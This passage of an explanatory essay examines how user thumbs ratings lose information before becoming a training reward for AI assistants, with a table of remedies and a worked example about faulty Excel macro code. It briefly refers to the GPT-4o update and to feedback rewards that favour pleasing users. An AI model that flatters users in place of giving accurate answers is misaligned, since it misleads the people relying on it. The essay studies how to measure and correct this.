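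Users also know things nobody else does, such as whether a joke suited their sister or whether a plan fitted their budget. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still called user feedback critical to its decisions and accepted responsibility for interpreting it correctly. A company that ignored its users might build an assistant that scores well on expert tests but that people find tiresome. A reasonable compromise is to let users judge what they can observe, such as whether an answer was clear or met their request, and to use other evidence for accuracy and long-term effects. But a single thumbs rating combines what users can observe with what they can't.

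### What each remedy can recover

No remedy helps at every step, and some make one loss smaller by making another larger.

| Remedy | Noticing | Clicking | Expressing | Conversion into a reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey | No help | Reduces self-selection, but people can refuse | Helps only if it asks for a reason | Gives a fairer average, but seldom a label for one answer | Interrupts people with nothing to report |
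| Question when the user seems unhappy | No help | Reaches people who complain only in the chat | Lets them describe a better answer | Provides corrections to learn from | Misses polite or silent users |
| Later rating | Helps if the outcome has become visible | Misses people who have left | Little help without a comment | Hard to link to one answer | Slow |
| Questions about particular errors | May prompt a check | Longer forms put people off | Strong help | Allows a separate reward for each fault | Takes users' time |
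| Training on written comments | No help | No help | Preserves what the user wrote | Avoids reducing it to a number | Little evidence from real users |
| Separate tests, with ratings kept out of the reward | Experts may see what users miss | Needs no clicks | Experts describe the fault | Removes the reward for pleasing users | Somebody has to think of the failure |

The Excel macro example shows how these methods could work together. Of the 10,000 people who ran the faulty code, 6,000 noticed the missing data, but the company received only 30 usable complaints. Suppose half of those 6,000 had complained in the chat. If software recognised 84% of their complaints and a tenth of those users answered a follow-up question, the company would have about 250 descriptions of the problem.

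The company could also ask 1,000 randomly chosen users of the macro a week later whether their data was still intact. About 400 of them would have believed at first that the code worked. If 200 of those had since found the gap and a fifth of the 200 answered, the company would hear from 40 people it could not have reached with any button under the original answer.

A test with a few hundred ambiguous requests to delete data could have found the fault before anyone lost a spreadsheet. But someone would have had to think of writing that test, and the idea may well come from reading one of those complaints.
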